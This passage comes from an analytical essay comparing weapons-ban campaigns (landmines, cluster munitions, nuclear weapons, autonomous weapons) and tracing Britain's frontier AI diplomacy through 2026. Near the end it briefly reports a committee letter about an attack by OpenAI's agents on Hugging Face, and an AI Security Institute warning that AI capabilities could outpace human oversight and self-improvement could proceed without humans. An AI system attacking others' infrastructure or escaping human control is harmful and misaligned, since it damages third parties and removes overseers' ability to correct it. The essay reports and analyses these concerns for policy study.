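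Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the countries that abstained in the 2024 vote. The last four have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A government that expects to fight a larger army has a reason to keep a weapon that might make up for a shortage of soldiers.

### The Seventh Review Conference

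The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty had been preparing for the one held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. The United States had proposed in October that governments spend five years on a non-binding document, while the NGOs and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a binding one within a year. By the middle of the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

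The talks ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the group's new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

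Nakamitsu has a point, since the previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument and this one is for the instrument itself. But the consensus rule still applies, so the states that would not accept the word "negotiate" in November can block a binding text in 2028.

Russia seems to have done the most to block a stronger result. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which retells a report in The Guardian, says Russia stalled from the first day. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had not acted in good faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The American position may still have mattered as much as the Russian one, because under the consensus rule the United States could have prevented a binding mandate on its own.

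The positions of some American allies are less clear. Antena 3 lists France and Germany, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that opposed a binding law. But WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), published as the conference opened, counts France and Germany among at least fifty states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Both may have wanted a binding text in principle but settled for less once it was clear the United States would refuse. Either way, probably fewer states would negotiate without the United States than called for a treaty.

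In 2011, supporters of the cluster munitions ban could reject a weak CCW protocol because they already had their own treaty. In 2026, the supporters of a strong rule had no such alternative, and they accepted the weak mandate.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on AI, responded by urging frustrated governments to take the issue to another forum (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). As far as published reports show, no government had offered to host a stand-alone treaty negotiation by early December 2026. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the result disappointing and promised to keep working for rules, but the report of her reaction in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan mentions no plan for a new conference.

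### Austria and the champion test

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen wrote in 2019 that the campaign still had no willing state sponsor. Austria has since come closer than any other government to sponsoring it, so Austria is the government to assess with the five-part test for a champion.

Austria names a rule, though not a very exact one. Meinl-Reisinger has backed a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and says no machine should decide to end a human life. The ICRC is more precise and wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and those that attack people directly. In 1996 Austria wrote the draft of the landmine ban within weeks of Canada's invitation. This time governments are considering the expert group's text, which the opponents helped to write. Still, I think Austria passes the first part of the test.

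Austria does not pass the second test, which is to convene a process with a deadline. It held a serious conference in Vienna, but no such process followed. The 2026 deadline came from the UN secretary-general, and the negotiations Austria proposed in November would have taken place in the CCW, where Russia was able to block them and did so.

Austria clearly passes the third part. It tabled the 2024 resolution with 27 co-sponsors and the 2025 one with about 30, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The seven states behind the November proposal also look like a core group. All except Panama had belonged to the core group on landmines or cluster munitions, or had sponsored the 2016 resolution that opened the nuclear ban talks, so they know how to run a negotiation outside the CCW.

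There is little evidence on the fourth part, accepting the rule at home. Accounts of Austria's work on autonomous weapons describe its diplomacy but mention no national ban like the ones Belgium passed on landmines and cluster munitions. A ban would presumably be easy for Austria, which campaigners do not list among the countries investing heavily in these weapons, and it would give other governments a definition to copy.

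Austria passes the fifth part of the test, because it has kept working for the rule through four rounds of votes and a defeat in Geneva. But Austria has risked less by persisting than Canada or Norway did, since both hosted conferences that other governments might not have attended.

That makes three parts out of five. Austria could pass a fourth simply by announcing a conference with a date.

### Too few victims, or no host

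One explanation for the delay is that the issue is too weak. Campaigners got a landmine treaty about five years after formally launching their coalition, while this campaign has gone more than thirteen years without one. Its subject was abstract and its victims were hypothetical. On this view, the weak issue also explains the missing sponsor, because ministers prefer causes that look winnable. The weapon's growing military value is another obstacle, since governments are now investing heavily in autonomy, whereas landmines were vital to few armies by 1997.

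The trouble with this reading is that governments are already sympathetic. If the lack of victims were the main obstacle, few of them should want a treaty. Yet about 50 governments publicly supported a landmine ban when Axworthy issued his invitation, and 30 wanted an instrument on cluster munitions when Norway announced its talks. Even the campaign's lower count for autonomous weapons, the 76 states of September 2026, is well above both. (Human Rights Watch gave a figure of more than 120 in 2025, probably because it counted general calls for a treaty as well as support for starting talks on the expert group's text.)

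These numbers and the order of events both support the other reading, that the campaign has enough support for a treaty but lacks a government willing to do what Canada and Norway did. In the campaign's first ten years, when it had no real sponsor, the CCW talks produced nothing of substance. After Austria and its partners took the issue to the General Assembly, the expert group finished a text and received a mandate to turn it into an instrument. We would expect this timing if sponsorship mattered, although the mandate is weak and other things also changed in those years.

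But I would not put too much weight on the number of supporters. A "legally binding instrument" could mean anything from a ban to a duty to keep a human somewhere in the process, so governments that agree on the phrase may disagree about the rule. Some probably want a treaty only if the United States joins. A government that hosted negotiations would find out how many supporters remained once both problems had come up, and Austria may have asked other governments privately and been discouraged by their answers.

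Recent wars might have fixed the issue's weaknesses, but sources disagree about whether autonomous weapons have been used in them. The Future of Life Institute said that these weapons were killing civilians. In the same month, the German news agency dpa, as relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, cited experts who saw no evidence that any army had used a fully autonomous weapon in armed conflict. In WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few places but had not become common. According to WGCU, Ukrainian civilians describe drones hunting them as they shop or go to school, but people still control those drones remotely.

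AI-assisted war is already causing harm. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. But if a person approves each strike, however hastily, the weapon falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and a treaty might not have protected the people it killed. Campaigners can also show photographs of the dead without being able to show that a machine made the decision. A doctor can often tell from a wound that a mine caused it, but the proof that a drone chose its own target may exist only in its software or in the records of the army that launched it. This is a problem for the attribute explanation's prediction that support will jump after visible harm, because the harm may be visible but hard to classify as harm from autonomous weapons.

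Battlefield use gives campaigners better evidence, but it can also strengthen opposition to limits by giving defence ministries more reason to want the weapon. Ukraine is a partial exception. At war and short of soldiers, it abstained in 2024, but by November 2026 it was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol.

I think that the issue's attributes help explain why the campaign spent ten years without a sponsor, and that the lack of a host explains more of what has happened since. A stand-alone negotiation would test this, because it would change the forum but not the weapon. The November compromise has made such a negotiation less likely for now. Norway announced its own talks on cluster munitions when the CCW would not even agree to start negotiating, but a government that did the same today would have to explain to its allies why it could not wait until 2028.

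## Studies that compare the explanations directly

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has had both a weak issue and no host, so its history can't show which did more to hold the treaty back. Two research projects covered many issues. In the first, researchers asked practitioners how organisations choose what to campaign on. In the second, researchers compared pairs of health problems that do similar amounts of damage but get very different amounts of attention. Neither project was designed to measure what a state champion adds, so the weapons cases remain the better evidence on that question.

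### How campaigners choose issues

Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, studied the human security network, a loose community of organisations that try to protect individuals from violence and other grave threats. They asked how the powerful organisations at its centre, which Bob calls gatekeepers, select issues. They held focus groups with practitioners and analysed the reasons that came up.

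The participants emphasised five sets of factors: the attributes of the "entrepreneur" who promotes a new issue, the attributes of the organisation that might adopt it, the broader political context, the attributes of the issue itself, and relations within the network, such as whether another group already works on the problem.

When participants evaluated specific candidate issues, they invoked issue attributes and network relations much more consistently than the other three factors. Keck and Sikkink were therefore right that practitioners care what kind of problem an issue is. But Carpenter and colleagues think scholars should pay particular attention to network relations, because these help shape how people perceive an issue's attributes. For example, a children's charity might leave a problem to disarmament groups because it involves a weapon, while the disarmament groups see it as a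 matter of child protection. Both would call the issue a poor fit, even though its victims are as sympathetic as those of other issues.

Relations between organisations may also explain how an issue with poor attributes gets adopted. The campaign against killer robots had no victims to present in 2013, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen point out that professional campaigners carry their expertise from one campaign to the next.

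How often people mention a factor is a poor guide to how much it matters. The political context affects every candidate issue, so someone comparing two issues has little reason to mention it, even if it decides whether either could succeed. People explaining their choices in front of colleagues may also prefer respectable reasons, such as the severity of the harm, to awkward ones, such as money. The study looks at which issues campaigners adopt, so it doesn't show whether governments respond to the same attributes when they decide on a treaty.

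### Three pairs of health problems

The second project, led by the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman and funded by the Gates Foundation, studied global health networks, the people and organisations that share a concern about a particular condition. *Four Challenges That Global Health Networks Face* (Shiffman, 2017) explains how the researchers paired tuberculosis with pneumonia (both infectious lung diseases), deaths of mothers with deaths of newborns, and tobacco with alcohol (both addictive). In each pair, policymakers give more attention to the first problem, although it causes no more disease than the second.

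The researchers looked at ten factors in three groups:

- The network: its leadership, governance, composition and framing.
- The policy environment: allies and opponents, funding, and norms.
- The issue: its severity, how tractable it is, and whom it affects.

The studies started from the presumption that none of the three groups takes precedence. They used process tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of events closely enough to see what led to what. The alcohol study, *The Global Health Network on Alcohol Control* (Schmitz, 2016), drew on 31 interviews and more than 500 documents. Twenty of the interviews were with members of the network, who may be inclined to believe that networks matter.

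| Pair | Results for the first problem | Results for the second | Main differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis and pneumonia | $1.4 billion from donors in 2014; a standard treatment strategy in 180 countries | Vaccine policies in 192 countries, but other measures lagging | Tuberculosis had old institutions, its own medical specialty and a largely agreed strategy. Pneumonia experts disagreed about what to do and whether to campaign separately from child survival. |
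| Maternal and newborn deaths | $3.0 billion from donors in 2014 | $613 million in total by 2010; a global action plan in 2014 | Campaigners presented maternal deaths as a matter of women's rights and recruited politicians. Newborn experts were united but relied on technical arguments. |
| Tobacco and alcohol | A binding treaty in 2003 | A non-binding strategy in 2010 | Tobacco campaigners agreed on the problem and built a broad coalition. Alcohol campaigners were mostly researchers from rich countries and faced rival definitions of the problem. |

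The project's concluding paper, *The emergence and effectiveness of global health networks* by Shiffman, Schmitz and colleagues (2016), describes networks as only one of many influences. Networks do best when their members agree on a compelling account of the problem and its solution and recruit allies outside the health sector. These two aims often conflict because new allies bring different views of the problem.

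The history of maternal mortality is the most persuasive evidence that agreement among campaigners and the way they frame an issue matter. Campaigners launched a safe motherhood initiative in 1987, then spent years arguing over whether skilled help at birth or emergency care mattered more. Many women's rights advocates stayed away because they thought the word "motherhood" reduced women to their reproductive role. In the mid-2000s leading campaigners agreed on a combined set of measures and began to stress rights and equity. In the late 2000s they helped secure an estimated $40 billion in commitments for women's and children's health, though not all of it was new money. Childbirth was at least as dangerous in the 1990s as in the 2000s, so severity can't explain the change. Political timing may explain part of it, since governments were falling short of a UN development goal on maternal deaths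 and felt pressure to act.

The attribute explanation fits newborn deaths less easily. More than 2.5 million newborns die each year in low-income countries, according to American University (2016), and it is hard to think of a more vulnerable victim. Yet the issue has had less support than maternal mortality. Keck and Sikkink's other attribute, equality, may explain the difference, because campaigners can present a mother's death as discrimination against women but have no similar argument for babies. The newborn network also started about fifteen years later, so it may need more time.

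### Tobacco, alcohol and the same forum

Only the tobacco and alcohol pair includes a binding treaty, so it bears most directly on treaties to limit frontier AI. Boston University's *Little progress on alcohol policy globally* (2020) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) used its rarely used treaty-making powers against tobacco, and that 168 countries signed the resulting treaty. The WHO could have used the same powers on alcohol, but its members adopted a non-binding strategy instead, so access to a suitable forum was not enough to produce a treaty.

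Uwe Gneiting, an Oxfam researcher who worked on the project, gives part of the reason in *What explains advocacy success in setting global agendas?* (2016), a guest post on Duncan Green's blog. Smoking causes disease more directly than drinking does, and no amount of smoking is healthy. Both facts make it easier to blame the industry. This explanation is close to Keck and Sikkink's theory. It also complicates the project's design, because the abstract of *A Framework on the Emergence and Effectiveness of Global Health Networks* by Shiffman, Quissell and colleagues (2016) describes the paired problems as having similar issue characteristics. If tobacco and alcohol differ in the characteristics that the attribute theory emphasises, comparing them cannot show that networks matter more than issues.

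Schmitz's account also makes one of the network explanations look weaker. Shiffman describes tobacco campaigners as a tight-knit group that treated the industry as the "vector of disease" and refused all contact with it. But alcohol researchers studied their industry the same way, and their network excluded anyone who took industry money. The alcohol campaigners had copied much of the tobacco campaigners' successful approach and still got only a voluntary strategy. Their coalition was narrower, and the memory of prohibition counted against them.

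In *Global Alcohol Harm Network*, a reply to Shiffman, Casswell (2017) puts more weight on the opponents. She argues that alcohol companies learned from what had happened to tobacco companies and framed the problem to suit themselves. If she is right, a campaign's success can make the next one harder, because other industries can learn from it. Frontier AI resembles alcohol more than tobacco, since most of its users see some benefit in it and its developers have many earlier industries to learn from.

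The project has two further weaknesses as a test. First, it examined ten factors in only six cases, so many different explanations would fit the results. If each factor could only be present or absent, there would be 1,024 possible combinations. Second, the researchers knew each outcome before they assessed the network. Shiffman rates the pneumonia network's governance as fragmented, partly because it has no single guiding institution. The maternal health network has no such institution either, but he rates its governance as cohesive. Someone who did not know which issue had won might have rated the two networks more alike, although the difference may be real, since Shiffman finds that the maternal health groups worked largely in tandem.

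State sponsorship is not one of the ten factors, although a sponsoring government could count as an ally. *State Support*, a published comment on Shiffman's article, argues that he underplays the role of states and that their support is a prerequisite for an effective network. A treaty requires state support almost by definition, because only states can conclude one. The health project did not collect the evidence needed to determine whether one government has to take the lead, which is a harder question.

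### The weapons cases side by side

The four weapons campaigns do differ in sponsor and forum, so they can provide more evidence about the effects of both. The table describes each issue as it stood when the main negotiation or campaign began.

| Weapon | Issue attributes | Sponsor | Forum and rule | Great powers | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | About 26,000 casualties a year; short causal chain; modest military value | Canada, with a core group | Separate conference; two-thirds vote available | United States joined the talks, then withdrew; Russia and China stayed out | Ban signed by 122 states in 1997; five members have left |
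| Cluster munitions | Fewer victims; short causal chain; greater military value | Norway, with a core group | Separate conference; vote available | United States, Russia and China stayed out | Ban adopted by 107 states in 2008; one member has left |
| Nuclear weapons | Extreme harm, but no use in war since 1945; short causal chain; central to their owners' defence | Norway at first, then Austria, Mexico and others | UN negotiation; decision by vote | United States, Russia and China opposed | 122 states voted for a ban in 2017; no nuclear-armed member |
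| Autonomous weapons | Few or no confirmed victims; long causal chain; growing military value | Austria, which has not hosted treaty negotiations | CCW; consensus | Russia and the United States opposed a binding mandate; China noncommittal | No treaty; expert talks continue until 2028 |

Consensus can also produce a treaty, although the rows could be read as showing that only voting does. In 1995, governments in the CCW banned blinding lasers by consensus, before the weapon had any victims, and the great powers could accept that ban. A consensus rule therefore matters mainly when some participant wants to block the result.

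All four campaigns faced great-power opposition, so it can't explain why three got a treaty and one did not. It does help explain which states joined, as NATO members' different choices on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons show.

The most useful comparisons are between negotiations on the same weapon in two forums. On both landmines and cluster munitions, governments agreed on a ban in one forum and not in the other, so the attributes of the weapon can't fully explain the outcome. But these comparisons can't separate the effect of the sponsor from that of the forum, because Canada and Norway each took over the leadership and moved the talks at about the same time. They also invited a more sympathetic group of states.

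Austria's record helps a little with that. It was a leading sponsor of both the nuclear ban and the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, and great powers opposed both. The nuclear negotiations produced a treaty in a forum where states could vote. The talks on autonomous weapons had been in the CCW since 2014, and in November 2026 opponents there could block the negotiations that Austria and six other states proposed. This suggests that the forum mattered, but the evidence is weak because the two weapons differ in so many other ways. Sponsors also usually have some choice of forum, so part of the apparent effect of the voting rule is due to the sponsor's decision.

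The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions used nearly the same method against different weapons. Both won a ban, but fewer states signed the cluster munitions ban. This suggests that the attributes of an issue affect how many governments join a treaty more than whether a determined sponsor can get one.

### When an easy issue attracts a sponsor

In all of these comparisons, governments may have sponsored issues because they already looked winnable. An attribute such as visible bodily harm may then help a campaign by attracting a sponsor. Suppose 60 per cent of issues with visible victims find a sponsor, against 10 per cent of abstract ones, and a campaign has a 70 per cent chance of a treaty with a sponsor and a 5 per cent chance without one, whatever the issue. Treaties would then follow for 44 per cent of issues with visible victims and 11.5 per cent of abstract ones, and a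 researcher who compared only the issues could miss the sponsor's role.

Issues with visible victims would then win 44 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05), and abstract issues 11.5 per cent. Two researchers could calculate correctly from these figures and reach different conclusions. One who ignored champions would conclude that visible harm nearly quadruples the chance of success, while one who compared only campaigns with champions would find that the issue makes no difference. The practical lesson for a campaigner with an abstract issue would be to look for a champion, because the campaign would then be as likely to succeed as any other that had one.

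If attributes also affect success directly, a champion would help less. No one can estimate these percentages from the real cases, but in those cases the number of supporters evidently did not decide which causes governments took up. Only eight states had shown support for a new instrument on cluster munitions by September 2006, yet Norway did not wait for more. No government has yet hosted negotiations on autonomous weapons, although 76 states wanted them in September 2026.

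The sacrifice a rule would require of its sponsor seems to matter more. Canada had friendly neighbours and little need for mines, and Norway could give up its cluster shells without leaving the American alliance. The sacrifice depends on the country as well as the weapon, so the same issue can suit one government and not another.

The best evidence on whether sponsorship itself matters comes from governments that gained or lost interest in a cause for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Norway took an interest in cluster munitions partly because of its foreign minister's years at the Norwegian Red Cross and the stray bombs at Hjerkinn. Neither made a worldwide ban much more likely except by giving the campaign a sponsor, and a ban followed within a few years, which is some evidence that sponsorship matters. A campaign may not need any particular sponsor, though. The Norwegian election of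 2013 removed the nuclear campaign's first sponsor for domestic reasons, but Austria, Mexico and others took over and the campaign still got its treaty.

Gneiting asked whether successful campaigners pick easy issues or make issues easier, and concluded that they do both. He distinguishes attributes that campaigners can hardly change, such as the number of people affected, from those that society assigns to an issue, such as who bears moral responsibility. Researchers could separate the two explanations more clearly by measuring the first kind of attribute before a campaign starts and leaving out the second. Impressions of how winnable a cause is belong to the second kind. Most observers thought a global tobacco treaty highly unrealistic only a few years before governments adopted one.

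### The claim that states ban only useless weapons

A more sceptical explanation is that governments ban only the weapons their armies no longer need, in which case neither the victims nor the sponsor matters much. The table fits this fairly well. Landmines had modest military value, and the treaty banning them attracted the most signatures. Cluster munitions were worth more, and their treaty attracted fewer. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

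Petrova answers the claim in *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility* (2010), arguing that campaigns change how governments judge a weapon's usefulness, so the question is not settled beforehand. Landmine campaigners did this in Norway by circulating the American study of mines in Vietnam. If cluster munitions had been useless all along, British diplomats would probably not have spent more than a year defending the newer models.

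The sceptics also risk arguing in a circle. If they infer from a ban that the weapon was useless, no ban can count as evidence against their view. A fair test would use what armies said and bought before the campaign. By that measure, cluster munitions were useful to several of the states that gave them up.

But Petrova's reply is limited, because campaigns are not the only thing that changes a weapon's perceived value. FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, titled its study of Finland's withdrawal from the landmine treaty "from dispensable to necessary", and Russia's war in Ukraine did much more to cause that change than any argument over mines. Campaigners have also not managed to change how useful states consider some weapons, as the nuclear case shows. It seems that military value limits which states will join a ban and how long they stay, and that campaigners can move that limit for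 weapons of middling value.

By this standard, a campaign to limit autonomous weapons is unlikely to succeed, because armies are buying more of them. A campaign to limit frontier AI may be even less likely to succeed, because the technology has commercial as well as military value. A government that accepted a limit would have to overrule its economic ministries as well as its generals.

### What a few cases can show

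A cause is necessary if the result never happens without it, and sufficient if the result always follows from it. A contributing cause only makes the result more likely. A small number of cases can refute a claim that a cause is necessary or sufficient, since one clear exception is enough, but can provide only weak evidence for such a claim.

None of the explanations identifies a sufficient cause of success. Landmines had the right attributes in May 1996, yet governments failed to agree on a ban. Sweden led a group of states that proposed a ban on cluster munitions in 1974, but it was not adopted. Alcohol campaigners had access to an organisation with treaty-making powers and secured only a voluntary strategy.

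Several supposedly necessary conditions also turn out to be unnecessary. The ban on blinding lasers shows that a treaty does not require existing victims or a forum that votes, and the landmine ban shows that it does not require American agreement. The case for sponsorship as a necessary condition is stronger, because one or more governments convened and led the negotiation of each of the three treaties in the table. But three cases are weak evidence. If only four in five such treaties needed a leading sponsor, three chosen at random would all need one about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51). The cases are also not independent, since many of the same diplomats and NGOs worked on more than one of them and copied what had worked before.

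Sponsors have secured treaties on three quite different weapons, despite states determined to block them, by negotiating without those states in a forum where they had no veto. No campaign in the table has won a ban despite such opposition in any other way. The attributes of the issue seem to influence how many and which governments join, and how easily a sponsor comes forward.

Even that combination may work less well now than it did in 1997 or 2008. Each of the three campaigns relied on NGOs that could operate across borders, and Hall and colleagues cite research finding that 130 countries have restricted NGOs' access to foreign funding. The combination also produces treaties that only willing states join, so a sponsor who copied Canada's method exactly could get a limit on frontier AI that excludes the United States and China, and therefore the leading developers.

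## Britain and frontier AI, from the Bletchley summit to the proposed Manchester Compact

In November 2023 Britain held the first global summit on the safety of frontier AI. By 2025 its ministers were talking mainly about investment and growth, and in autumn 2026 a new prime minister asked the world's largest economies to agree on guardrails. Britain's alliances barely changed in those three years, so these shifts help show why a government takes up this issue or turns away from it. But even Britain's most ambitious proposals have not included limits on frontier AI.

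### The Bletchley summit

In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. He recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. That November he brought governments and leading AI companies together for the summit at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others broke German codes in the Second World War.

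Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the Bletchley summit, according to the Armenian news site Mitk. They agreed to work together to manage the risks of frontier AI, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026), and acknowledged that it might cause "serious, even catastrophic harm". They also backed an independent international report on what frontier AI could do and how dangerous it was. Britain commissioned the report and ran its secretariat. On the second day, a smaller group of countries and the companies agreed that they should collaborate on testing the next generation of models, according to the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak founded at the summit.

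No government promised to forbid, cap or delay any system, and none opened treaty negotiations. This helps explain how Britain got both the United States and China to sign. By signing, the two countries showed that they would discuss catastrophic risk with each other, but gave little indication of what they would give up to reduce it.

The AI Safety Institute was the summit's most durable result. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that only governments can run some tests, because they involve national security and require secret knowledge. It adds that the institute's evidence would lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance". The government committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House, a London foreign policy think tank, compares unfavourably with what the major AI companies spend in a week.

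### Growth before regulation

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". At a later summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, Keir Starmer's government joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing statement. The government said the statement offered too little practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The objection was respectable, because the summits after Bletchley had moved away from frontier risks towards innovation, inclusion and sustainability. Still, the refusal put Britain on the same side as an American administration that objected to most regulation of AI.

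A few days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a release from his department, DSIT, explained that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

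Kyle said that the institute's work would stay the same under its new name, and in his Munich speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he raised the question of how AI could undermine human control. But ministers now made a different case for the work. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, so security would help growth. A government that makes this argument can keep testing models, but it will find it awkward to ask other governments to hold the technology back.

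The government never introduced the promised bill. When more than 100 parliamentarians called for stricter rules in December 2025, Kyle's old department replied that existing regulators already covered AI and that this framework could keep pace, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. This answer fits the uses of AI better than its development. A medicines regulator can examine an AI system that diagnoses patients, but no existing regulator is responsible for deciding whether a company should train a more capable general-purpose model.

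LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece by a Labour supporter of the bill, blames the delay on "competing priorities". Chatham House says more bluntly that the government pledged regulation but then focused on securing American investment and making the business environment more like America's. The two accounts are compatible, since investment was one of the priorities. Norway faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, when a ban would have meant losing something its main ally provided, but Britain stood to lose commercial as well as military benefits.

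### Burnham offers an honest broker

Andy Burnham seemed to have little interest in AI when he became prime minister in July 2026. Politico interviewed officials, ministers and people in the industry about how his attitude changed, and Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports its findings in Greek. A week into the job, Burnham posted a video asking whether AI could build a train, and he had to be persuaded to give AI its own Cabinet minister.

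Burnham's aides attribute the change to many reports on how fast AI was advancing, and to several people who kept telling him that it mattered, including Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, intelligence officials and King Charles. The plan did not depend entirely on him. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary until his government abolished her ministry, says ministers had discussed making AI central to Britain's G20 presidency before he took office.

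Victims and NGOs played little part in this account, although more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a campaign group's demands the previous winter. It looks more like Evangelista's story of Soviet arms control, in which experts with access to leaders got them to listen to warnings about a danger that had not yet arrived.

On 22 September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology (The Journal, 2026). Burnham's model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to draft principles that each country then applied at home (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU*, 2026).

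Unlike a champion, which names the rule it wants, a broker looks for terms that every party can accept. Burnham also announced a partnership between British and American defence officials to put AI into military use faster (*UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, The Business Times). The partnership supports his claim that Britain is America's closest ally, but it probably makes Britain a less convincing broker in Beijing.

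That week 22 governments endorsed a Norwegian-Finnish call for binding safety measures, and Britain was not among the original signatories. Mitk quotes an unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking, who said that Burnham's team wanted more international cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, warned that holding back was also risky, because France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of the lead if they could.

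Britain did not join Norway's call, but on 12 November ministers from the two countries signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two governments plan to share methods for testing advanced AI and to look for ways their separate diplomatic initiatives could reinforce each other. The statement creates no legal obligations, and much of it concerns computing infrastructure and defence.

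### The institute as a diplomatic resource

The AI Security Institute gives Britain something to offer other governments. American and Chinese bodies have drawn on its example, according to LabourList. In May 2026 it agreed to work with its Australian counterpart, and in June it issued a joint statement with Germany. It also belongs to an international network of institutes that compare testing methods, and it has brought foreign partners into a £27 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV puts the American equivalent's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

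Independent evidence on failure rates helped to win the cluster munitions ban. The institute could provide similar evidence on frontier AI by giving smaller governments an assessment that does not come from the developer. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries for this reason.

Unlike Norway, which could test shells that its own army owned, the institute needs American companies to give it their models. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model. Mitk reports that the White House had told Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. If so, the United States can cut off the access to models that Britain relies on to influence it.

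The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the withheld model in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The same month, a parliamentary committee wrote to the government about an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the letter, published by UK Parliament, the committee asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether ministers were considering a law.

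### The institute's letter and the four guardrails

Burnham gave his fullest account of his policy on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He relied heavily on a letter in which the institute told him that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The institute believed that AI's capabilities could, on the present course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

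The institute called this a possibility that remained "highly uncertain", but it was more definite about existing safety techniques. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its view that these have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A reader can accept the institute's view of safety techniques without believing that a loss of control is likely.

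Politico's source says that after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham asked the institute to set out its gravest concerns in time for the hearing. A letter commissioned this way will probably emphasise the worst possibilities, but that doesn't make it wrong. The uncertainty stated in the letter suggests that the institute did not simply supply what a politician needed.

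According to the same source, the attack convinced Burnham that the matter had become serious. It forced the department to take some services offline, and he told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet identified them. He also said that British organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he did not break the figure down.

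10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four guardrails that Burnham wants countries to agree on. The table adds a judgement on whether each would be a limit on frontier AI.

| Guardrail | What it would ask for | Would it limit development or release? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Only if a developer had to stop when it could not show control |
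| Openness | Developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | No |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can examine how developers manage risks | Only if failing a check blocked a system |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Not as written, though a strict version could stop some releases |

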